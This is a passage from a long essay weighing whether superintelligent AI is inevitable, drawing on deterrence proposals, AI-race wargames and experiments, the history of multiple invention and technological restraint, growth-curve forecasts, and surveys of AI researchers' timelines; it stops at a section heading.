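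*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but expects it to slow AI down, not halt it permanently. It also warns of military escalation. If developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a missile strike would be the only remaining threat, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. So MAIM might delay superintelligence, perhaps at considerable risk, but a delay probably would not refute the claim that it will come eventually.

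### Simulated races

Intelligence Rising is a strategy game about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. Two teams represent governments, such as the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses two policy actions of almost any kind and divides its research effort among technologies that lead towards AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. Teams can keep their moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice, and the last roll may determine whether the finished AI is safe.

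Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly use words rather than counts to report how often things happened. Companies almost always raced when their research was public. In most games, governments raced through companies they supported, and in a large minority they competed directly. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator could then ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team cheated.

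No team delayed deploying a finished system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew about the risks, and some had spent the game warning others about them. Some teams did pause earlier, before anyone had built the most advanced systems, and these games often ended better.

In quite a few games, the side that was losing attacked to stop the leader. These attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that rivals would resort to sabotage. They are less encouraging about deterrence, because the prospect of an attack had not made the leader stop.

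These results are not estimates of what real governments would do. The designers deliberately set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made technology advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality. A game took less than five hours on average, and players faced no real consequences for gambling with humanity's future. Most players were from Europe and North America, so the apparent caution of "China" in many games is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would act.

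The evidence also comes from just three facilitators, who helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they shared lessons as they went along, so the games were not independent trials. Intelligence Rising can reveal ways for an agreement to collapse that its designers might not have thought of, but not how likely a collapse is.

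Laboratory experiments use simpler rules and give every player the same choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired people anonymously, with each representing a company. A game lasted at least five rounds and ten on average. Players could develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had taken the most development steps at the end achieved "technological supremacy". Players who fell behind were more inclined to develop unsafely. Similarly, in the version of the precipice model where teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions. But the players were choosing only how to race, so their behaviour does not show whether they would have agreed not to race.

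*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests language models in a similar game with two to five players. A company that moves faster risks losing its own final reward, so the danger falls mainly on that company, whereas a superintelligence could harm everyone. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across the seven models tested, and the average rates of safe play hid large differences in how the models responded to opponents and to their own position in the race. Giving a model verified arithmetic or changing the format of its answers could also alter its later moves under the same rules. If a government planner used such models to predict a rival's behaviour, the predictions might reflect the choice of model and the wording of the prompt more than the rival's likely behaviour.

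## What the history of invention shows

The history of earlier tempting and dangerous technologies is a check on conclusions drawn from equations and games. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the strongest case that this history points to inevitability. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides now, and that machines will eventually do virtually all human jobs. The three run Mechanize, a start-up whose stated aim is "the full automation of the economy", and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their stake in automation is a reason to check their evidence carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

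### The stream and the valley

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can ban some technologies and promote others, but this only delays the water in reaching the valley floor. Physics determines part of the course because each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could have made a telescope before learning to grind lenses, for example. Economic incentives determine the rest, since somebody will take each step soon after it becomes possible.

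Their evidence comes partly from inventors who independently made the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out the modern process for smelting aluminium. They also point to societies that shared many techniques and institutions without having had any contact, such as the Aztecs and the Spanish before 1519. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

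The argument for full automation starts by comparing two ways of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Since a machine could in principle do any task, the same reasoning applies to almost every job. According to this argument, companies that automate fully will beat those that only give their workers better tools, and a country that refuses AI will fall far behind.

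Barnett and colleagues make two claims of very different strength in their essay. They first say that the course of civilisation is already fixed, to a first approximation, which is close to law-like inevitability and an extreme form of technological determinism. Later, they allow that people can hold back a technology that has good substitutes or brings benefits slowly, and claim only that prevention fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". This weaker claim, of practical inevitability, is much easier to defend.

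Even full automation would not be a singularity by itself. Machines that could do every job could also do AI research, so Good's feedback loop could start, but the history of aluminium smelting does not show whether the loop would speed up or slow to a stop.

### How common is multiple invention?

Multiple invention means that several people independently invent or discover the same thing at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in a paper titled *Are Inventions Inevitable?* According to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*, they thought further research could extend the list considerably. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260 cases by 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work, quotes the hypothesis he drew from them, that all scientific discoveries are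 "in principle multiples". On this view, a seemingly lone discoverer just got there first, and the others then stopped looking.

A list of examples can show that multiple invention happens, but not how often, because it leaves out inventions that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the frequency. In a 1966 survey, 1.2 percent of scientists said that somebody had already beaten them to the results of their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. Another study compared 1,329 official disputes over who had invented something first with the 6.3 million patents granted from applications made over a similar period.

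In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) examined about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions. For 105 of them, he found at least one other person who had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one. For 72, two or more people had succeeded or come close.

| What the researchers counted | Share with more than one discoverer |
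|---|---|
| US patents, 1998–2014 | about 0.02% |
| Scientists' current projects, 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | at most 5.6% |
| Historic inventions, 1800–1970 (successes and near-successes) | 38% |

Potter's figure depends on many judgement calls. It is often hard to tell whether two inventors were independent, and he excluded cases such as that of Thomas Hancock, who apparently began work on vulcanised rubber after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But most of the gap between the rows is probably due to important problems attracting more people. Protein structures that several teams solved independently received an average of 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others. Lemley similarly reports in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies found near-simultaneous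 inventors for almost all of them.

This supports Barnett and colleagues' argument. Clancy concludes that several people are likely to discover an idea when its importance is clear in advance, and few inventions are more clearly important than a machine that can do all human work. If one AI company closed tomorrow, its rivals would very probably make the same advances before long.

A breakthrough can become much less likely if most of the teams pursuing it close. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton to support the claim that discoveries are inevitable, but Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned that this is true only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians usually know who solved a problem, but not how many others tried and failed. If funders cut the number of people working on a problem, Merton wrote, the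 discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. Suppose that fifty teams each have an independent 5 percent chance of a breakthrough in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 92 percent, but with two teams it is only about 10 percent.

Clancy also estimates how long the world might wait for an idea if its original discoverer gave up. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2 to 3 percent a year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody has done so after twenty years. For an important idea with a 10 percent yearly chance, that falls to 12 percent. Extending the calculation to a century leaves only about a 13 percent chance that everyone misses the ordinary idea, even at 2 percent a year. So a low rate of rediscovery can cause a long delay and still make eventual discovery very likely, provided that people keep looking.

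### What the lists leave out

Every list of inventions, including Potter's, contains only things that somebody invented, so it leaves out machines that nobody thought of or that an engineer sketched and abandoned. A high rate of multiple invention among the successes therefore doesn't show that people invent most of what could be invented.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many possible major inventions could have been missed. Suppose each one attracts successful inventors at random, with an average of *m*. Under the Poisson formula, the chance that nobody succeeds is *e*^−*m*, and the chance that exactly one person succeeds is *m* × *e*^−*m*. In Potter's sample, 38 percent of the inventions had more than one success or near-success, which implies an *m* of about 0.89 and about a 41 percent chance that nobody succeeds. Counting all 105 cases with any rival effort raises *m* to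 about 1.44 and lowers that chance to 24 percent.

The model shows that Potter's figures are compatible with a world in which people failed to make a quarter or more of the major inventions open to them. Its results are not real estimates of how many inventions the world missed, however. People usually stop working on a problem once they hear that somebody has solved it, which hides would-be second inventors and makes the missing share look too large. Some inventions are also much harder to think of than others, which makes the missing share look too small.

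Hindsight makes successful inventions seem more inevitable. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* describes how people look back on a run of coincidences that led to a surprising result and conclude that the discovery must have been "in the air".

Technologies also don't always appear soon after they become possible. In another essay, excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter gives the example of the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Its scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Barnett and colleagues give an example from AI with a much shorter wait. They infer from the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around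 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This is a fair example of a quick response, but companies had to choose to design and buy those chips, so when GPT-4 became possible depended partly on people's decisions.

### Societies that developed apart

Barnett and colleagues list irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero, currency, standing armies and tax-collecting bureaucracies among the things the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common. Independent societies seem to converge on some broad solutions, and the more often they do, the less likely it is that each solution was an accident.

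*Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the essay, uses the same societies to argue the opposite. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport, even though the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long. A common explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the llamas' backs. Whatever the reason, a society can have an invention and a possible use for it without connecting the two.

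Two conflicts that separated scientists came close to being natural experiments. Clancy describes research on the First World War, which cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. Their citations of enemy work fell 85 percent from prewar levels, and the topics of the two sides' papers drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians also specialised in different fields. When the Soviet Union opened up, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet colleagues had worked extensively on problems like one that had stumped him for twenty years.

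These cases contradict the Aztec comparison less than they seem to, because they concern finer detail. Clancy suggests that if the trunk of human knowledge were cut down, it would grow back in much the same shape, but the branches and twigs might not. Barnett and colleagues can accept this, since they say only "roughly". But "roughly" can cover differences that matter a great deal to the people involved, such as whether a society invents a weapon before or after the defence against it.

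Convergence is also least informative about the events most like a singularity. Several societies took up farming independently, so their histories can be compared. But the Industrial Revolution started only once, in Britain, and spread before anyone could see whether an isolated society would have industrialized on its own, so we cannot judge from it how likely industrialization was.

### Technologies that people held back

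Barnett and colleagues discuss several attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchies failed to censor the printing press effectively, smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. In each case, the technology already existed and the authorities were trying to stop it from spreading. Copying is usually much easier than inventing, so these failures are weak evidence that nobody could prevent a first invention. Even attempts to stop copying sometimes succeed for a long time. For example, China kept the secret of silk production from the West for many centuries.

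The next table covers six technologies that people held back from developing or using. Some were already in service, and others were barely past the laboratory stage.

| Technology | Who held back | Why | For how long | How restraint broke down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | The United States from 1969, then most states under a treaty in force from 1975 | Doubtful military value, fear of their spread, revulsion | More than 50 years | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme until at least 1992 |
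| Human cloning | Dozens of governments by law, and scientists elsewhere by custom | Danger to mother and child, moral objections, little demand | Since the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997 | No confirmed case |
| Heritable gene editing | Most governments and scientists | Unknown harms that descendants would inherit | Until 2018, and largely since | He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, edited embryos that became three children |
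| Supersonic airliners | The US Congress, which ended funding in 1971, and regulators, who banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 | Noise, fuel use and cost | About 50 years over the United States | Concorde flew mainly over oceans from 1976 to 2003; in 2025 a presidential order told regulators to lift the ban |
| Solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) | Parties to the UN biodiversity treaty from 2010; Harvard, which cancelled an experiment in 2024 | Possible side effects, fear that it would weaken efforts to cut emissions | Since about 2010 | A start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 |
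| Nuclear power | US utilities from the late 1970s; Italy and Germany, which closed their reactors | Cost, accidents and waste | About 30 years in the United States | France and China kept building, and American construction resumed in 2013 |

The Soviet programme is the most worrying entry in the table. The Soviet Union co-sponsored the treaty but expanded its work on biological weapons after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. The treaty had no inspectors who could check this, so a large state was able to break the most important promise in the table for nearly two decades while its rivals suspected this but had no proof.

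The ban on heritable gene editing failed differently. No authority stopped He Jiankui, and the world learned what he had done only after the first babies were born. But other scientists condemned the work instead of rushing to repeat it, a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China tightened its laws. A rule can survive a violation if the violator gains little and nobody else feels forced to do the same.

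Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many contemporaries thought them inevitable. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. In a comment on the project, Maas says there are about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more investigation.

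Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued along similar lines in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. One of her examples is the vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that she says kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators barred human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s. Demand for a cheap vaccine must have been strong, so caution held up a valuable technology for decades, although no rival state was using the vaccine to gain an advantage.

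Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because dangerous weapons are memorable and the ones never built are little known. Lists of multiple inventions also leave out what was never built, which makes them look like stronger evidence of inevitability than they are. Lists of restraint have the opposite bias, because their compilers go looking for examples, so neither kind of list shows how often people hold back from building a technology.

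The motives for holding back are also uncertain. Maas says that electric cars lost out in early twentieth-century America because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Weak batteries are at least as likely an explanation, and if they were the reason, nobody was holding back. In other cases, officials cancelled a project because it cost too much, seemed unlikely to work or belonged to a rival department. Maas finds only a few cases in which concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public opinion seems to have been decisive.

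### Does restraint need a weak incentive?

Barnett and colleagues respond to most of the examples in the table. Nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams could replace it. Cloning would take decades or even centuries to produce a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. Concorde burned a great deal of fuel to save a few hours. They think the proper test is a technology with irreplaceable abilities, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite efforts to stop them.

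Their pattern fits much of the evidence. The United States found it easier to give up biological weapons because it already had nuclear ones. Maas, too, finds that restraint was more likely when a technology took a long and uncertain time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these conditions absent or weaker for AI, which already earns money at every stage.

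But the answer can easily become circular. If the only evidence that cloning offered a weak incentive is that nobody cloned anyone, then no act of restraint could count against the theory. Drago calls the position unfalsifiable for this reason. To avoid the circularity, one has to judge the incentive by what people believed at the time. Soviet leaders thought biological weapons were worth an enormous investment just after American leaders had decided they were not. The incentive evidently depended on what each government believed about the weapons and its enemies.

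The history of nuclear weapons supports Barnett and colleagues' argument less than they suggest. Sweden gave up a serious weapons programme, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990. These decisions show that treaties, alliances and changes in the threat a country faces can weaken the incentive to have such weapons. They don't prove that governments will ignore a strong incentive, because both countries had reasons to think they could manage without the bomb, and many other states relied on an ally's arsenal. The stream essay treats incentives as part of the landscape, but governments created many of them. In 1900 no international body could inspect a country's factories for forbidden weapons, but inspectors now do this for both nuclear and chemical weapons.

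However, governments have been much better at limiting how many countries own nuclear weapons than at preventing their invention. Before the United States succeeded in 1945, no government that seriously tried to build the first bomb stopped out of fear of what it would do. Most of the restraint came later, when everyone knew that the weapon worked and had seen what it did to two cities. If the first superintelligence were uncontrollable, nobody would have a chance to learn in this way.

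### Delay, direction and prevention

History most strongly supports the claim that people can delay a technology. The delays range from a few years to centuries, and some were accidental. Mechanised sawmills came late to England because investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas suggests that early investment in other AI methods may have delayed neural networks by decades. Neural networks still arrived, which is consistent with Barnett and colleagues' view. But a delay of that length could decide whether researchers learn to control a dangerous machine before somebody builds it, and it would certainly matter to the people alive in the meantime.

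The argument of Barnett and colleagues also depends on delay being possible. They say that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it, and they want engineers to help them hasten it. Drago finds it odd to recruit for something inevitable, and compares it to Marx writing a pamphlet to bring about a revolution he thought was a law of history. Someone can believe that an outcome is inevitable and still want it sooner, so the recruiting isn't quite a contradiction. But if a few dozen engineers can bring the date forward, other people can presumably push it back. Like Vinge's argument, Barnett and colleagues' essay may help to bring about what it predicts.

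The evidence that people can change the direction of technology is also fairly good. Drago's main example is renewable energy. Solar panels once cost far too much to compete with coal, but governments subsidised them until mass production made them cheap. The subsidies changed the incentives, so companies eventually wanted to buy the cleaner technology. This is an example of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Drago wants the same for AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them. He co-founded a company, Workshop Labs, that builds such systems, so he too has a commercial interest in the view he is defending.

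This part of the reply is weaker. A kilowatt-hour from a solar panel does the same work as one from a coal plant, but a tool that needs a human operator may never match a machine that doesn't. Drago wrote in 2025, when AI agents were clumsy and assistive tools were plainly more useful. Agents have improved a great deal since. Subsidies might delay the loss of jobs, but nobody has shown that they could make workers who use assistive tools permanently competitive.

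Even if the outcome of technological development were fixed, there could be different ways to reach it. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who accepts much of technological determinism, observes that not all water has reached the sea, since some sits in lakes and glaciers for thousands of years. The essay also compares how British colonies became independent. Most would have left the empire eventually because it was too expensive to last, but Canada and Australia left gradually and peacefully, whereas the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

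History provides much less evidence about permanent prevention, because we can only observe that a ban has lasted so far. The longest deliberate case here is Japan's restriction of firearms, which Maas puts at 250 years, and foreign warships exposed the disadvantage it had created. The ban on human cloning has held for 29 years. With a 10 percent risk of failure each year, it would have had about a 5 percent chance of lasting that long, so an annual risk a little below 10 percent is hard to rule out. The record also fits an annual risk of 0.1 percent, which would give the ban about a 90 percent chance of surviving another century. Barnett and colleagues are right that one generation without cloning is little evidence that people can resist a technology for ever, but it is also little evidence that they can't.

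The standard for a successful ban also differs between technologies. The treaty on biological weapons survived the Soviet programme, and the rule against editing embryos survived He Jiankui's violation, because in both cases the damage was limited and other people could respond. A ban on superintelligence might not survive its first violation. If one secret project could start an intelligence explosion, the ban would have to be followed more strictly than the treaty on biological weapons has been.

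## Forecasts of a singularity and how they have fared

If the singularity is the next stage of a long trend, extending that trend should show roughly when it will come. The American historian Henry Adams tried this before electronic computers existed. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1904 he based a "Law of Acceleration" on the growth of coal output. He later extended the law to human thought, and by 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams believed that coal output had been doubling about every ten years. If that had continued, the world would have mined nearly 6,000 times as much coal in 2025 as in 1900, but it mined about 12 times as much.

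### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law allows for growth in any one technology to slow eventually. Kurzweil (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, explains that evolution uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so each stage goes faster than the last. He counts technology as a continuation of evolution. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he describes the history of computing as a "cascade" of S-curves. Each kind of machine improves slowly, then explosively, then levels off as its potential runs out, and by then another kind has taken over.

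Whether these S-curves add up to an exponential depends on when each new technology arrives. Suppose each one has a ceiling ten times as high as the one before. The table shows the year progress reaches each ceiling.

| Ceiling | A new technology every 10 years | Each wait a fifth shorter | Each wait twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 18 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 24 | 70 |
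| 10,000 | 40 | 30 | 150 |

If the waits between new technologies are equal, growth is exponential, at about 26 percent a year. If each wait is a fifth shorter than the last, growth is faster than exponential, and infinitely many new technologies arrive within 50 years. If the waits double each time, growth slows down. The law assumes that a big enough successor always arrives on time. Computing has had a long run of such successors, from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes to chips, but airliners today fly at about the speed of a Boeing 707 from 1958.

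Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing data points that fitted his curves. Kurzweil replied that the trend became clearer as he added more devices, and that no calculator from 1901 could match one from 2001 for value. This is a good answer for computing, but more data on calculators cannot show that the law holds for everything else.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the law of accelerating returns as Kurzweil's proof that the singularity is inevitable. It gives his two best-known predictions, that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The 2045 date depends on choosing a billion as the threshold. If intelligence doubled every year, a billionfold increase would take thirty years and a thousandfold increase ten. An exponential curve looks the same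 at both points and never reaches infinity, so it has no natural place to put a singularity.

Theodore Modis, the forecaster who expects S-shaped growth, objects that growth under competition always levels off. Rabbits in a meadow multiply quickly while there is plenty of grass, then more slowly as they compete for what is left. The standard formula is:

rate of change of N = r × N × (1 − N/M)

Here N is the number of rabbits, r is their growth rate when food is plentiful and M is the most rabbits the meadow can feed. When N is 5 percent of M, growth is still 95 percent as fast as exponential growth, so an observer would hardly notice the difference. When N is half of M, the percentage growth rate has fallen by half. Modis thinks that technological change as a whole follows this kind of curve, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the first part of it for an exponential.

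The difficulty with this method is estimating the ceiling. Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72 percent of the population, but it has passed 90 percent in the United States. Smartphones and cheaper connections probably reached people who had never wanted a desktop computer, and Kurzweil could fairly call that growth a new S-curve. A forecaster cannot tell from the shape of a flattening curve whether another is about to begin.

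### The formula that reached infinity in November 2026

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a paper on the timing of intelligence explosions, begins with the most famous curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a formula to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The 2026 paper came out that October, a month before the date, and noted that the population was still finite.

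Most population models assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population develops better technology and grows faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population and obtained:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *t* is the year, and 2026.87 falls on 13 November. The typical error was about 7 percent, which is remarkably small for a formula with three constants. These are its values for the start of each year, with the approximate real population:

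| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was larger than the formula predicted. It then fell behind quickly. The formula implies growth of 3.7 percent a year in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020, while the real rates were about 1.3 and 1 percent. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date a margin of five and a half years either way, so a finite population on 14 November did not strictly refute them. But even with the latest date in that range and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020.

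The fit failed because people changed how they used their wealth. For most of history, better technology let people feed more children, and the larger population developed better technology. From the 1960s, in one country after another, richer and better-educated parents had fewer children. Technology no longer increased the population, although a larger population still produced more technology. The original paper had considered this possibility and proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady by bringing the average family down to just above two children, but said that setting one up would be extraordinarily difficult. The world has since come close to that family size, mostly through the decisions of individual couples, although China and some other countries used coercion.

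The formula is a case of the growth equation for self-improving AI with *e* close to 1, and people control a link in that loop too. The trend had lasted a hundred generations, but it ended within one when people stopped turning more wealth into more children. The blogger Scott Alexander, in an essay he calls very speculative (read on the SSC Podcast, 2019), raises the possibility that AI could restore the loop by letting people turn wealth into researchers without raising children. If he is right, the failure of von Foerster's date is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, though much stronger evidence against treating a good fit to the past as a law.

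### Dates chosen by judgement

Most people who have predicted when thinking machines would arrive relied on their own judgement rather than a formula. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, collects their failed predictions. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human's work within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. In 1988 Moravec expected humanlike abilities by about 2010. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century".

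The website counts Good's forecast as falsified, which is too harsh. If he meant a 55 percent chance, he allowed a 45 percent chance of being wrong, and a single miss is weak evidence of poor judgement. Simon and Minsky did not allow for error in their forecasts. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 ends in four years, and Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is about three years away.

A predicted event can still happen after the forecast date has passed. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It did happen, but it took 39 years. People who believe the singularity is inevitable can cite this example.

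### What researchers expect

Surveys have the advantage of asking many people the same question before anyone knows the answer. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, whose 2023 round repeated almost all the questions from 2016 and 2022 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those they contacted.

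*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that researchers gave a median probability of 20 percent that technological progress would become about ten times faster within two years if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers also assessed the argument that a feedback loop, with AI doing nearly all research, would make progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Slightly over half thought this argument had about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. Most of them evidently took an intelligence explosion seriously, but the typical researcher did not expect one soon after machines surpassed people at every task.

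The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the same survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The equivalent date for machines that could fully automate every occupation was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. The results also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts must use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's answers and to merge the curves.

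*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a later survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, conducted in December 2024. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open mathematical problem as difficult as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years before the estimated date.

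The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how easily readers can misunderstand a survey. Its report originally gave a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected this wording after a critic objected. The average expert had predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, which can differ from the probability of rapid progress. For example, an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to describe it as rapid, would answer 25 percent.

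Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it would naturally follow from that automation, but they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

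### Who answers the question

The interviewees were not a random sample of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part. They found seven of the 25 interviewees by searching for publications on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and recruited ten more through recommendations and professional contacts. This is a sensible way to find people who have thought about the subject, but people who consider it silly are less likely to write papers about it or spend an hour discussing it.

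A low response rate could have a similar effect in a large survey. Suppose that 53 percent of those who answered thought an intelligence explosion was at least as likely as not, but only 30 percent of those who did not answer would have agreed. With a 15 percent response rate, the true figure for everyone contacted would be about 33 percent. Nobody knows how much the views of those who did not answer differ, or in which direction. A larger sample would not help if the same sort of people kept answering.

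People's expectations about AI also influence whether they study it and where they work. Someone who thinks AI will never amount to much has little reason to spend ten years studying it, and a researcher who expects an explosion may move to a company that is trying to cause one. The difference between academics and company staff may reflect what the staff already believed when they applied, or what they have seen inside their companies. Owning shares in an AI company might also affect a person's judgement.

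The public is not selected by profession in this way, but pollsters have mostly asked how quickly AI should advance. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. These results do not show how many people believe superhuman AI is inevitable, because someone who wants a slowdown may still think that nobody can bring one about.

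### How recent forecasts have scored

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared the predictions of several groups with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical forecasting, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too low. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but the best system had reached 94 percent by September.

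Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. On the kind of curve these tests follow, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20, so a system with a very low score may be close to a rapid rise. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has not been one.

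Company leaders did well in Todd's comparison because they were only slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months generally happened in six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression. By August it had graded five of the twelve prominent predictions it follows, and only one of those had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and one that AI would have made radiologists obsolete.

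The two results conflict less than they seem to. Todd forgives a prediction that comes true a year late, whereas the Ledger counts it as a miss. Todd also relies largely on test scores and revenue, while the Ledger picks the most prominent claims, which tend to be the boldest. Neither uses a random sample of forecasts, so it is fair to say that recent predictions about test scores and revenue were too cautious, but not that predictions about AI in general were.

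### The shift in November 2026

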